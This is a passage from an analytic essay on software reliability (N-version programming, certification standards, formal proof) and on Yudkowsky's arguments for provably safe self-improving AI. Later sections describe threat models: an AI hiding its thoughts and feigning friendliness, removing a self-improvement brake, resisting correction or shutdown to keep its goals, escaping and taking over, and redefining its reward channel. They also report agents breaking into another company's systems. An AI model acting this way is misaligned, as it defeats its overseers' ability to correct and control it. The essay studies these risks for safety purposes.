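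The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 130 times in the million test inputs. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight of the 27 programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, and the data would have supported a far higher one.

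Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in mathematics but not in arithmetic with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Of two programs with this fault, one failed 231 tests and the other failed 37 of those same tests and no others.

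These programmers had not copied from one another. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too. This is a common-cause failure caused by the problem itself, so separating the teams doesn't remove it.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and that a stricter development process would have eliminated most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had published no test of independence for their own programs. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had run such a test on 20 programs, written by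 a method close to the one the critics recommended, and had also rejected independence. That answers the objection well, although other problems might produce different results, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem they studied.

Voting among three versions reduced failures to about four inputs in 100,000, which made these systems some 17 times as reliable as single programs. An engineer who assumed that the versions failed independently would have predicted about one failure in a million inputs, which is too low by a factor of nearly 40.

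A better experiment could not justify the calculation for aircraft. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures happen once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence would predict. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no coincident failures, and the engineers might conclude that the versions failed independently. To rule out this rate of coincident failure, they would have to run the long test that N-version programming was meant to make unnecessary.

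The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost long held the technique back, and that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. Lower cost does not by itself make the versions fail independently.

### What regulators accepted instead

The committee behind DO-178, the standard for airborne software, considered setting a numerical limit on software errors. It left the limit out because it concluded that no available method of estimating errors was reliable enough. The standard instead regulates how developers work. They must write down requirements, trace each piece of code to a requirement, review and test the code, and keep records. These demands grow with the harm a failure could cause.

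DO-178B, the 1992 version, also requires tests of the most critical software to exercise the program's logic thoroughly. Suppose the code lets the wing spoilers open only if there is weight on the wheels and the throttle is at idle. In one test, both conditions hold. A second test changes only the weight and a third only the throttle, to show that each condition can alter the outcome by itself. These tests can expose a mistake in the logic, but they do not yield a failure rate.

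Littlewood and Strigini's harsh summary of the policy was that regulators required a very low failure probability and, since nobody could demonstrate it, would certify the software by some other, insufficient method. Their doubt about relying on the development process is partly statistical. Suppose a company has used one method on ten projects and every product met its target. For someone who began with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next product will also succeed is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 per cent. That leaves a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target, which is high when the target is a failure probability of one in a billion. Hardly any method has even this record, because it takes so long to find out whether a product met such a target.

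Some people accepted their argument but drew the opposite lesson, that the committee was right not to ask for 10⁻⁹ if nobody can demonstrate it. Ladkin (2005) thought it best to give up claims of such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that uncertainty remains when people stop expressing it as a probability. To choose between two sets of working practices, someone still has to argue that one makes accidents rarer. This seems right, but a regulator who must decide about an aircraft today still has little to rely on beyond good practice and judgement.

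Designers could also rely less on any one program by using dissimilar redundancy, in which systems that differ in design back each other up. The A320 has two kinds of computer for pitch and roll, with different processors and different software, and a mechanical connection to the rudder and the tailplane trim in case all the computers fail. After Knight and Leveson's experiment, no one could simply multiply the failure rates of the two kinds to estimate the chance of both failing. But the mechanical backup contains no software, so it cannot share a programming mistake with the computers.

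British nuclear guidelines went further and barred analysts from assuming that a safety-critical program would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety systems. Testing can support the once-in-10,000 claim, because about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure give 95 per cent confidence in it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worried that a developer who only followed a standard might miss chances to reduce risk. The limit that Butler and Finelli found therefore applies to extreme targets, which designers can sometimes avoid setting.

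### Proof as one piece of evidence

Formal methods, the branch of computing that develops machine-checked proof and with which MIRI later had some contact, offer another way past the limits of testing. Engineers mostly use them to prove selected properties of a program, such as its timing. A flight-control program that computes the right answer too late has still failed, and tests may never happen to produce the slowest case. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Kästner (2015), who worked for a maker of analysis tools, wrote that engineers can prove an upper bound on running time even for complex single-core processors. For some hardware no such proof is possible, and he advised choosing more predictable hardware instead of relying on statistics. The 2011 revision of the airborne software standard, DO-178C, came with a supplement that allows developers to replace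 some tests with formal proof.

The seL4 kernel shows how much a proof can cover. Its specification describes in logic what the kernel does in response to each request from a program. The developers proved that, under the assumptions described earlier, the C code never does anything the specification forbids, whatever requests arrive and in whatever order. The kernel therefore never overruns a buffer, follows a null pointer or gets stuck in an endless loop. A further proof shows that one program cannot alter another's data unless the system's configuration permits it. With a suitable configuration, an aircraft maker could run a flight-control program and a cabin display on one processor, and the display could not overwrite the flight-control program's data. But the flight-control program might still move the rudder the wrong way, because the proofs cover only the kernel.

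In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini expected that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they thought no such problem yet existed. Their first reservation was that a proof may contain a mistake, and finding the mistake does not reveal how often the program fails. They thought better tools could greatly reduce this problem, but such tools would not resolve their more fundamental worry, a mismatch between model and reality like the one that invalidated the proof of binary search.

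By 2011 they had found a place for proof inside a probabilistic argument. A proof is evidence that a program has no faults, rather than direct evidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can attach a probability to the program being fault-free. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of a failure in 30 years. If engineers are 90 per cent sure that the program is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is also at most 10 per cent. No feasible test could show that the failure rate is that low, but a proof might well justify being 90 per cent sure of perfection. The two claims are not fully equivalent, since a program that turns out to be imperfect could fail on its first flight.

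Proof can also justify some of the multiplication of failure probabilities that Knight and Leveson's result had ruled out. Suppose a reactor has two separate shutdown programs. One is complex, and tests show that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands. The other is simple enough to prove correct, and engineers are 99 per cent sure that it is perfect. Both can fail only if the complex program fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple program is perfect does not depend on the difficulty of a particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply to at most one in a million. This holds only if the doubts about the two programs are unrelated. If both teams worked from the same mistaken requirement, the product is too low.

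Here proof and tests each supply one of the two factors in a probabilistic risk assessment. The 99 per cent is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained that after 20 years of better tools and growing experience, nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

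## Creating Friendly AI (2001): no unrecoverable error in the first version

The Singularity Institute's first detailed plan for a safe self-improving AI relied little on proof. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) repeated his rule that any kind of thinking with a "provably correct implementation" is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. He described a perfect Friendly AI, one that creates no risk at all, only as an exercise before turning to real designs. For those he used ideas familiar from bridge engineering, such as worst-case loads, safety margins and layers of checks. But his requirement was stricter than a bridge engineer's, because the first AI to grow beyond human ability had to get there without a single unrecoverable error.

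### The toll bridge

Someone planning a toll bridge can be conservative in two ways. To forecast revenue conservatively, the planner assumes that half as many people as expected will cross. To design the bridge conservatively, the engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, most of them driving fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to think like the engineer, and he drew up a table of both kinds of assumption. These are some of its entries, in simpler words:

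| | Cautious forecast | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI takes months or years to pass human ability | AI becomes superintelligent in weeks or hours |
| Human involvement | AI needs people's help to improve itself | AI improves itself with no human input |
| Power | AI must cooperate with people to survive | AI has its own advanced nanotechnology |
| If something goes wrong | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | "Get it right the first time" |

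Yudkowsky explained the last entry as "zero nonrecoverable errors" in the first version. He thought programmer error "nearly certain", so he required only that every error be recoverable. He argued that nobody could make even a theoretical case for Friendly AI without first showing that the design could recover from its programmers' mistakes. In a second table, he told designers to allow for buggy software, unreliable hardware, an AI that hides its thoughts, and programmers who make fundamental philosophical errors.

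Yudkowsky justified planning for the extreme case by pointing to its stakes. An AI that controls traffic endangers a few million people, while a superintelligence endangers everyone. With about six billion people alive in 2001, a 0.1 per cent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of six million, comparable to the certain loss of everyone the traffic AI endangers. He treated this arithmetic as rough and used it only to argue that designers should consider a scenario's stakes as well as its probability.

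Yudkowsky wanted to "oversolve" the problem of Friendly AI and win with "plenty of safety margin". For example, he thought the AI should stay Friendly even if radiation flipped bits in its memory, because goals too fragile to withstand this would probably not survive the AI's redesign of its own mind.

American regulators licensed early reactors in a similar way, and both approaches depend heavily on the choice of worst case. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a designer can always make assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible, but he gave no rule for where to stop. He also thought a very rapid rise in ability was the most likely scenario, whereas a bridge engineer does not expect the convoy of trucks that the bridge is designed to hold.

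Another weakness of the bridge comparison is that it assumes a system that handles a hard case will also handle easier ones. A bridge built for tanks will carry a minivan, and Yudkowsky inferred that an AI that stays Friendly when armed with nanotechnology would probably stay Friendly when running traffic lights. But software doesn't work this way, since a program that handles a large input correctly may fail on a smaller one. Nobody knew whether an AI's goals would behave more like the bridge or the program.

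### Checks, a recorder and a brake

Yudkowsky's "layered mistake detection" has an AI check a plan while inventing it and again when it is finished. The AI also checks whether an action could have large, irreversible consequences, and if so looks further ahead to see whether they are bad. Dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window, for example, deserves more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. Yudkowsky conceded that a final check only partly makes up for a danger the AI overlooked while planning. All these layers run in one mind with one body of knowledge, so they are less independent than a relief valve and a blast wall, and a single gap in that knowledge could defeat them all.

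The flight recorder would sit outside the AI. If the hardware is fully deterministic and the recorder stores every input with its exact timing, programmers can reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. Yudkowsky worried that an AI whose goals had gone wrong might pretend to be Friendly until nobody could stop it. At some moment such an AI would have to decide to hide its thoughts, and programmers could keep searching the recording for that moment as their tools improved.

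But a full replay takes as much computing as the AI has used so far, and Yudkowsky did not expect the institute to be able to afford a recorder at the start. He also thought the recorder would ease anxiety far more than it would reduce risk. Unlike an aircraft's flight recorder, which helps engineers prevent the next crash, this one helps only if the programmers find the deception while they can still switch the AI off.

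Yudkowsky's most concrete proposal was a brake on self-improvement, which he called controlled ascent. He illustrated it with a system like Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat. According to Yudkowsky, when Lenat first switched Eurisko on, nothing guarded against runaway self-improvement except that the program happened to be incapable of it.

Suppose a similar system normally makes 1,000 small improvements to itself a day. A counter checks the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour. If 50,000 improvements accumulate without a programmer's approval, the system stops improving itself and calls the programmers. If the total still reaches 51,000, the system saves its state and shuts down.

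Yudkowsky called this a makeshift safeguard. The counter would not detect a rise in the quality of improvements, and an AI that could rewrite its own code might remove the counter, perhaps mistaking it for a bug. A more advanced AI would therefore have to want to pause because it accepted that it might be wrong, but the safeguard would then depend on the same goals it is supposed to protect.

None of these numbers came from data. Yudkowsky came closest to a probability calculation when he discussed breeding AIs by mutation and selection, a method he considered unsafe. He suggested screening for harmful mutations twice, first with a tenth of the available computing power and then with all of it. He supposed that for every harmful mutation that got past both screenings, a thousand would get past the first and be caught by the second. The breeders could therefore infer that the first screening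 was probably adequate if the second never caught anything, but they should abandon the method if it caught even one mutation.

This is defence in depth with an assumed ratio, and it has the weakness that Knight and Leveson had found in separately written programs. A mutation that is hard to detect in one screening is probably hard to detect in the other too, and if both miss it, the breeders have no sign of it.

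### The first-try argument

Yudkowsky has repeated the argument behind "get it right the first time", with some changes, for more than two decades. It has four premises:

1. An AI's capability may rise fast, from below human level to far above it.
2. A capable enough AI can prevent people from correcting it or switching it off.
3. If its goals are wrong at that point, the failure is final.
4. Trials on weaker systems do not settle how a stronger one will behave.

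If all four are true, the first system that can prevent correction must be safe from the start, and its builders must establish this without having tested such a system.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that Yudkowsky first posted in 2022, calls this moment the "first critical try" and treats it as the source of nearly all the danger. He thought people with unlimited retries would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He said he was not asking for "provable" alignment (an AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its builders intended). He would even accept a powerful AI with up to a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he doubted that anyone was on course to build one that safe. The first-try argument is therefore compatible with a very loose safety target. It concerns the evidence builders can have beforehand and their inability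 to recover from a failure afterwards.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler (2025), reviewing the book, quotes their description of a gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap," they write.

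### Testing the premises

As evidence for a fast rise, Yudkowsky cited AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. This shows that human ability is not necessarily a limit. It is weaker evidence about an AI that redesigns itself, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for barely justifying their account of how superintelligent AI will come about, including a fast takeoff.

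However, the argument depends less on rapid AI progress than it seems to. Even if AI improves slowly, some system will be the first that could successfully resist correction. But with slow progress, the systems just before it will resemble it more closely, so trials on them will be more informative.

Yudkowsky has long argued that a superhuman AI could prevent humans from correcting it. In 2001 he thought an unFriendly one would probably mean a total loss for humanity even if it were kept in a basement with no internet access and only a text terminal. In *AGI Ruin* he imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins, which assemble into a microscopic factory. Asterisk's reviewer questioned the assumption that other systems could not monitor or counter such an AI. Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently intelligent systems would cooperate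 with one another and leave humans out. Neither side can test its view on an existing system.

People may survive losing control of an AI. Adler reports that Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of catastrophic AI risk, fully expects an AI to escape from a laboratory some day, spread across the internet like a virus and do significant damage, but doubts that it could cause human extinction. If he is right, people could permanently lose control of one AI and still learn enough to build the next one differently. Lawfare also says that the 2025 book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

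The premise about trials on weaker systems has the most support from ordinary engineering. A good record with one method is weak evidence about the next product unless that product is of the same kind as the earlier ones. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a stronger AI may be different because it may begin to deceive its programmers only at a high level of ability. He adds that a system has no real option to kill them until it expects to succeed, and by then the trial is no longer safe.

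Researchers can try to provoke such behaviour early, in a harmless setting, but they would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce it in the right form, and find a remedy that still works on the stronger system. Yudkowsky thinks this unlikely, though he grants that builders can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. The premise is therefore a convincing reason why nobody can be sure of a stronger system. To show that disaster is nearly certain, as the title of their 2025 book suggests, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that what people learn from weaker systems will not be enough.

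### Failures that people could correct

One objection is that AI has developed step by step, and people have corrected its failures along the way. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that August that it had traced the attack to its agents and moved to contain them.

The reply is that the argument concerns the first unrecoverable failure, and this one was recoverable. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn in their book that there might be no "warning shot" before superintelligence.

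This reply is logically sound, but no number of corrected failures could refute its conclusion, though they can still be evidence for or against its premises. If developers catch each new generation of agents sooner, it becomes less plausible that the next will be able to prevent correction, and more plausible if they catch each one later. OpenAI identified its agents about a week after the attack had ended, which was soon enough in this case but would have been too late against a system that needed only a few days.

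Developers might also try to give themselves a second chance, for instance by detecting a failure early and switching the AI off before it can escape. Controlled ascent was an early scheme of this kind. Adler answers that such a scheme must itself work the first time it matters. But he is torn, because he feels it should be possible to add robustness somehow.

He may be right, because a simple barrier can be easier to get right than the complex system it guards. The reactor shutdown program, for example, is simple enough to prove correct. But unlike a reactor, an AI that knows about the barrier might look for weaknesses in it, and then the failures of the AI and the barrier would no longer be independent.

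### Space probes and bridges

Engineers sometimes face a first try that they cannot fully rehearse. Adler explains that a spacecraft's designers can only approximate the conditions in the Martian atmosphere until it gets there. The Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, cost more than a hundred million dollars. But a space agency that loses a spacecraft can build another with a few years' work and some hundreds of millions of dollars, and its engineers can learn from the first attempt. The failure that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would leave nobody to try again.

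They also compare superintelligence with nuclear reactors, and AI again looks harder. Nuclear scientists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction grows out of control, but nobody knows the corresponding point for an AI. Rocket engineers can navigate precisely even to unfamiliar destinations, whereas Adler likens AI companies' methods of giving a system particular goals to alchemy.

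These comparisons show that talented teams can fail on a first try even when careers and fortunes depend on success. They do not show how often such teams fail, because a list of failed projects leaves out the ones that worked. They also give no reason to prefer proof over other kinds of care, since engineers prepare for single attempts with margins, tests and backups as well. Two decades after the toll bridge comparison, Yudkowsky still held up bridge engineers as an example in *AGI Ruin*, complaining that AI developers looked for flaws less diligently than engineers double-check an ordinary bridge.

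### How much risk to accept

Yudkowsky's 2001 standard of "zero nonrecoverable errors" still allowed some risk. He wanted a Friendly AI to be less likely to go wrong than a human mind that had been copied into a computer and raised itself to superintelligence. If it was not clearly that safe, the extra risk of using the current AI instead of waiting for a better one should at least be small compared with the risk of a planetary catastrophe from other causes, such as biological warfare or somebody else's unFriendly AI. A safety engineer would call this a residual risk, which Yudkowsky would accept because delay is dangerous too.

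Yudkowsky took small risks seriously. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the chance of igniting the atmosphere was allegedly three in a million, and he approved of the physicists who did the calculations and wrote a paper showing that it could not happen. He was disturbed that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever considered Eurisko a risk.

He soon stopped reasoning about acceptable risk in this way. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled realising in late 2002 what his AI proposals of 1997 would have done. He had argued carefully for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake, and he now thought that taking that risk would have killed him. Having the best available project would not have protected him, because he was "not being graded on a curve". He concluded that he could have saved himself only by refusing to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

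A reader objected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who waited would probably not be first. Another replied that there is no point in being first unless the plan leads to a good outcome. The reply gives a good reason not to launch a dangerous AI, but it does not stop others from launching one. Yudkowsky's new rule required positive knowledge of safety before the first try, and he eventually sought that knowledge in mathematical proof.

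## Yudkowsky's argument from a billion self-modifications (2005–2013)

An AI that rewrites itself must keep its goals intact through every rewrite. Even if each rewrite is very unlikely to corrupt them, the small chances can add up until corruption is likely. Yudkowsky thought proof could prevent this, and this probabilistic argument became his main argument for proof.

### An invariant for a changing program

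*Technical definitions of FAI*, a message to the SL4 list (Yudkowsky, 2005), defined Friendliness for technical purposes as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". An invariant is a statement that stays true at every step of a process. In binary search, for example, the target number stays between the two markers on every pass. For an AI, the invariant would be a statement about its goals, and each rewrite of its code would be a step. If the statement is true of the first version, and every version makes only changes that preserve it, it is true of all later versions. Yudkowsky wanted the AI itself to verify its code.

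Yudkowsky wrote that designers should assign a probability to errors in the transistors and in the chip's specification, and make sure that a single flipped bit could not destroy the system. He followed the approach of *Nanosystems*, K. Eric Drexler's book on machines built atom by atom, in which Drexler calculated a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴ for a mechanical logic unit. Even if an AI made a billion changes and each relied on a billion such units, the chance of any failure would be only about 10⁻⁴⁶. But that figure covers only the causes of failure included in the calculation. As with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one in a trillion for three control rods, any realistic probability that the model is wrong is far larger than the failure probability it produces.

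A proof also doesn't show that the programmers chose the right invariant. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that provably keeps maximising its "reward channel", which its programmers think of as a big green button. The AI might redefine the channel as an internal counter that it can easily increase. If the counter still fits the formal definition, the theorem holds, but "you would have proved something unhelpful".

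He therefore wanted the AI to examine how its programmers had arrived at the invariant and to report anything that a person would call a mistake. For this check he would accept much less than for the transistors, "say, 90%" probability. He listed four problems:

1. Find a class of invariants that a self-improving system can provably keep.
2. Build a system that proves it keeps one.
3. Find a reliable way to turn a human intention into an invariant.
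4. Intend something good.

Proof alone can solve only the first two problems. If the AI could be at most 90 per cent sure that the invariant matched the programmers' intention, about 10 per cent doubt would remain however good the chips and proofs were. A safety engineer would probably work on the third problem before improving the hardware.

### Chips and pills

People often told Yudkowsky that an AI able to edit its own code would remove any constraint. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) answered with a thought experiment about Gandhi. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would probably refuse it, because he does not want people to die. Similarly, an AI would usually have a reason to keep its present goals.

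But an AI could still change its goals by accident. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* addressed this problem with an analogy to computer chips. A manufacturer cannot repair a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove parts of the design correct, with people guiding the proof and a machine checking it. Yudkowsky pointed out that a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. People cannot be trusted to check such a long proof by eye, and the provers of the time could not find one alone, because the number of possible steps to search grows exponentially. An AI might combine a person's ability to invent designs with a machine's ability to check them. He offered this as one way an AI might keep its goals through many rewrites, without claiming it was the only way.

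A chip's specification can state exactly what the circuit must output for each input, since everyone agrees on what multiplication is. The analogy is incomplete because nobody had a comparable statement of what a Friendly AI should want.

Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for guarantees about what an agent was trying to do, but did not expect any about how its dealings with the world would turn out. Someone who inspected Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could not tell whether it would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but might be able to tell that it was looking for winning positions. An agent can learn from a failed tactic and try another, but when it rewrites itself, it may have to make "a million code changes" in a row without a single catastrophe. They therefore asked for proof where they thought an error would be unrecoverable, and accepted trial and error elsewhere.

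### The arithmetic

In a 2013 online discussion, Yudkowsky based his argument on a billion self-modifications instead of a million. He wrote that if each one carries an independent chance of warping the AI's goals, the chances add up to near certainty. He thought it looked possible to avoid this recurring risk because computer chips are almost perfectly deterministic. He denied that he was seeking perfect safety. He thought an AI designed to avoid the recurring risk could still fail, but that one designed without this protection was certain to fail.

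Let p be the chance that a single change corrupts the goals, and let n be the number of changes. If the chances are independent, the goals survive all the changes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). This is the same formula as for a flight-control program that has to run many hours without failing. For a billion changes it gives:

| Chance of corruption per change | Expected corruptions | Chance that the goals survive |
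|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | about 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 37 per cent |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 90 per cent |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 99 per cent |

The total risk depends on np, the number of changes multiplied by the chance of failure per change. Yudkowsky's claim that any independent chance of failure adds up to near certainty is therefore too strong, since a chance of 10⁻²⁰ per change would still be negligible after a billion changes. But keeping the total risk of a billion changes to 1 per cent requires a p of about 10⁻¹¹. With a million changes, p could be a thousand times higher, about 10⁻⁸. Neither number of changes came from an actual design.

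Testing cannot show that p is this low before the AI is in use. By the rule applied to aircraft software, 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻¹¹ takes about 3 × 10¹¹ trials without a failure, or 300 complete histories of a billion changes each.

The effect appears even with far fewer changes. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, simulated a program that repeatedly adjusts its settings for a numerical calculation. When the program adopted every change that passed a quick screening, about 76 per cent of runs adopted at least one change within 40 rounds that brought no improvement. A constant chance of about 3.6 per cent per round would give the same result. Most engineers would tolerate one useless adjustment, but the argument about goals assumes that even one corruption would be too many.

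### Why a long proof does not wear out

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that the risks from each change are independent. Suppose each of a billion changes has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, but only because there is a one-in-a-million chance that the AI's design contains a flaw that would make every change corrupt them. The total risk is then one in a million, however many changes the AI makes.

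Shared causes make failures more likely to happen together. This makes a reactor more dangerous, because harm requires all the barriers to fail. But a chain of rewrites goes wrong if any one of them does, so for a given risk per rewrite, the chain is safer when failures happen together.

Each step of a valid proof applies a rule that cannot lead from true statements to a false one. If the axioms are true and the checker applies the rules correctly, the conclusion is true whether the proof has ten steps or ten billion. A person who overlooked one error in a million steps could let through 10,000 errors in a proof of ten billion steps. A checking program applies the same few rules each time, so the risk of error depends on whether those rules and the program are correct, not on the number of steps.

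The remaining doubt concerns what all the proofs share, such as the axioms, the checker, the hardware model and the specification. If there is a 2 per cent chance that one of these contains a fatal mistake, the total risk is about 2 per cent after the first change and remains so after the billionth. In 2013, Yudkowsky similarly described theorems as roughly as strong as their axioms, not perfectly strong. He added that the eventual solution might not use theorems, although it might have a similar logical character.

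Random hardware faults are an exception, because a new one can occur at every change. Ordinary redundancy helps against them because stray radiation seldom flips the same bit in two machines. Suppose a flipped bit makes the checker accept a bad change one time in a million. If two machines must both accept the change, and their faults are independent, both will wrongly accept it one time in 10¹². Over a billion changes, the total risk is 0.1 per cent.

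The drawback of concentrating the doubt is that a false assumption undermines every proof that rests on it. If the specification is wrong, an AI that proves each rewrite correct will preserve the mistake. An AI that rewrites its own checker also faces a technical difficulty, because a theorem of logic makes it hard for a system to trust proofs made by a successor as strong as itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to get around this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

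### Chances that shrink

The chance of corruption need not stay the same from one change to the next. If the first change carries a risk of e/2, the second e/4, and the kth e/2ᵏ, the risks of infinitely many changes add up to e. If e is 1 per cent, the goals have at least a 99 per cent chance of lasting forever, even though every change carries some risk. Wu and colleagues make the same point against the idea that any error rate above zero must eventually lead to failure.

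The risk would not necessarily fall. As an AI grew more capable, it could check each change more carefully than the last, but it might equally decide that a fixed risk of one in ten billion was good enough and use its computing power elsewhere. The halving schedule is also impossible to meet in practice, because the risk of the hundredth change would have to be below 10⁻³².

Wu and colleagues proposed a less demanding schedule of error limits. Their system is based on Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, but it accepts statistical tests instead of proofs. The probability that the kth test wrongly approves a change is at most δ/(k(k + 1)), and these limits sum to δ. If δ is 5 per cent, the limit is 2.5 per cent for the first test and 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for the billionth.

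Meeting such a strict limit takes fewer test cases than it might seem. Suppose a change truly raises the average score by one percentage point, and the test should approve it nine times in ten. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 240,000 test cases are enough for the first change, and about 1.3 million for the billionth. The number grows slowly because the test measures an average over many cases, and as cases are added, chance quickly becomes an unlikely explanation for a steady improvement.

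But the method doesn't replace proof, because corrupted goals might show themselves in only one situation in a billion, or only once the AI is powerful enough to act on them, and the average score would hardly move. Detecting a fault that rare by testing would again take billions of trials. Wu and colleagues also assume that the AI cannot rewrite the evaluator, the test data or the error accounts. Their method requires each test to be valid for the change it examines, but the tests need not be independent of one another.

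Yudkowsky raised a similar difficulty in 2013, when a critic suggested that he use a martingale, a standard tool for bounding risks over long periods. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures how sound the AI's goals are, with 0 meaning that they are lost for good. If the number starts at 0.99 and no change lowers it on average, the chance that it ever reaches 0 is at most 1 per cent, even if individual changes are risky. Yudkowsky replied that he could not see where the guarantee for each step would come from. Statistical tests supply one only while conditions stay the same, and an AI changes those conditions as it grows more capable. He identified the hard part, but did not show that only proof could provide the guarantee.

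A falling risk may also limit how much an AI can improve. In the preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that the improvement would be very small if a classifier, which sorts changes by how safe they appear, had to keep the total risk bounded. Safe and unsafe changes often look alike, so a classifier strict enough to stop nearly all the unsafe ones also stops nearly all the safe ones. In his example, a classifier that lets through one in a million unsafe changes lets through at most about 87 of every million safe changes, whereas a verifier that accepts only what it can prove safe lets through about 500,000.

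The figure of 87 assumes that safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on whatever the classifier measures, and a better measurement would let through more. Scrivens also concedes that his general impossibility result does not cover some very slowly falling schedules. As a test, he built a verifier for GPT-2, a small language model, which accepts a change only if it is too small to use up a calculated safety margin. It let through about 35 per cent of the safe changes, but at that scale even this proof depended on uncertain estimates of how strongly the model reacts to a change. The comparison also makes proof look better than it should if finding a usable definition of "safe" is the harder task.

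### Errors that someone repairs

The calculation treats every corruption as permanent. If someone finds and reverses most of them in time, the risk depends on the chance that a corruption goes uncaught. With p at one in a million, a billion changes produce about 1,000 corruptions. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, the checks can miss no more than one in 100,000 of them.

That is very demanding for a single check. If programmers paused the AI after every 50,000 changes, as in Yudkowsky's controlled ascent, they would review it 20,000 times, and about one in twenty of the intervals between reviews would contain a corruption. Two checks that each missed one corruption in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if they failed independently, but Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that they would.

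An AI that has made itself worse at chess or at writing code still has a reason to fix the fault, but an AI whose goals have changed would want to keep its new goals, even against its programmers' wishes, for the same reason that Gandhi wants to keep his. Self-repair is therefore most doubtful for the errors that concerned Yudkowsky. People or other systems can still reverse those errors from outside, as long as they can see the change and the AI cannot stop them. The compounding argument thus depends on a premise from the first-try argument, that at some level of capability nobody will be able to step in.

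Perhaps only a few changes could affect the goals. If one in a million does, a billion changes include 1,000 such changes, and at a risk of one in a million each, the total risk is about 0.1 per cent. To limit their number, an engineer would try to keep the goals in a small, protected part of the program, much as seL4 keeps one program from altering another's data. But this separation could fail, as Yudkowsky's reward channel shows. The AI can change what it counts as reward, which changes the effect of the instruction to maximise reward without altering the instruction itself.

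### Systems that people train

AI now plays a large part in building AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's statement that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that, according to Anthropic, no AI yet designs its own successor without human help, and it is not inevitable that one will. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* covers doubts about how near such a system is.

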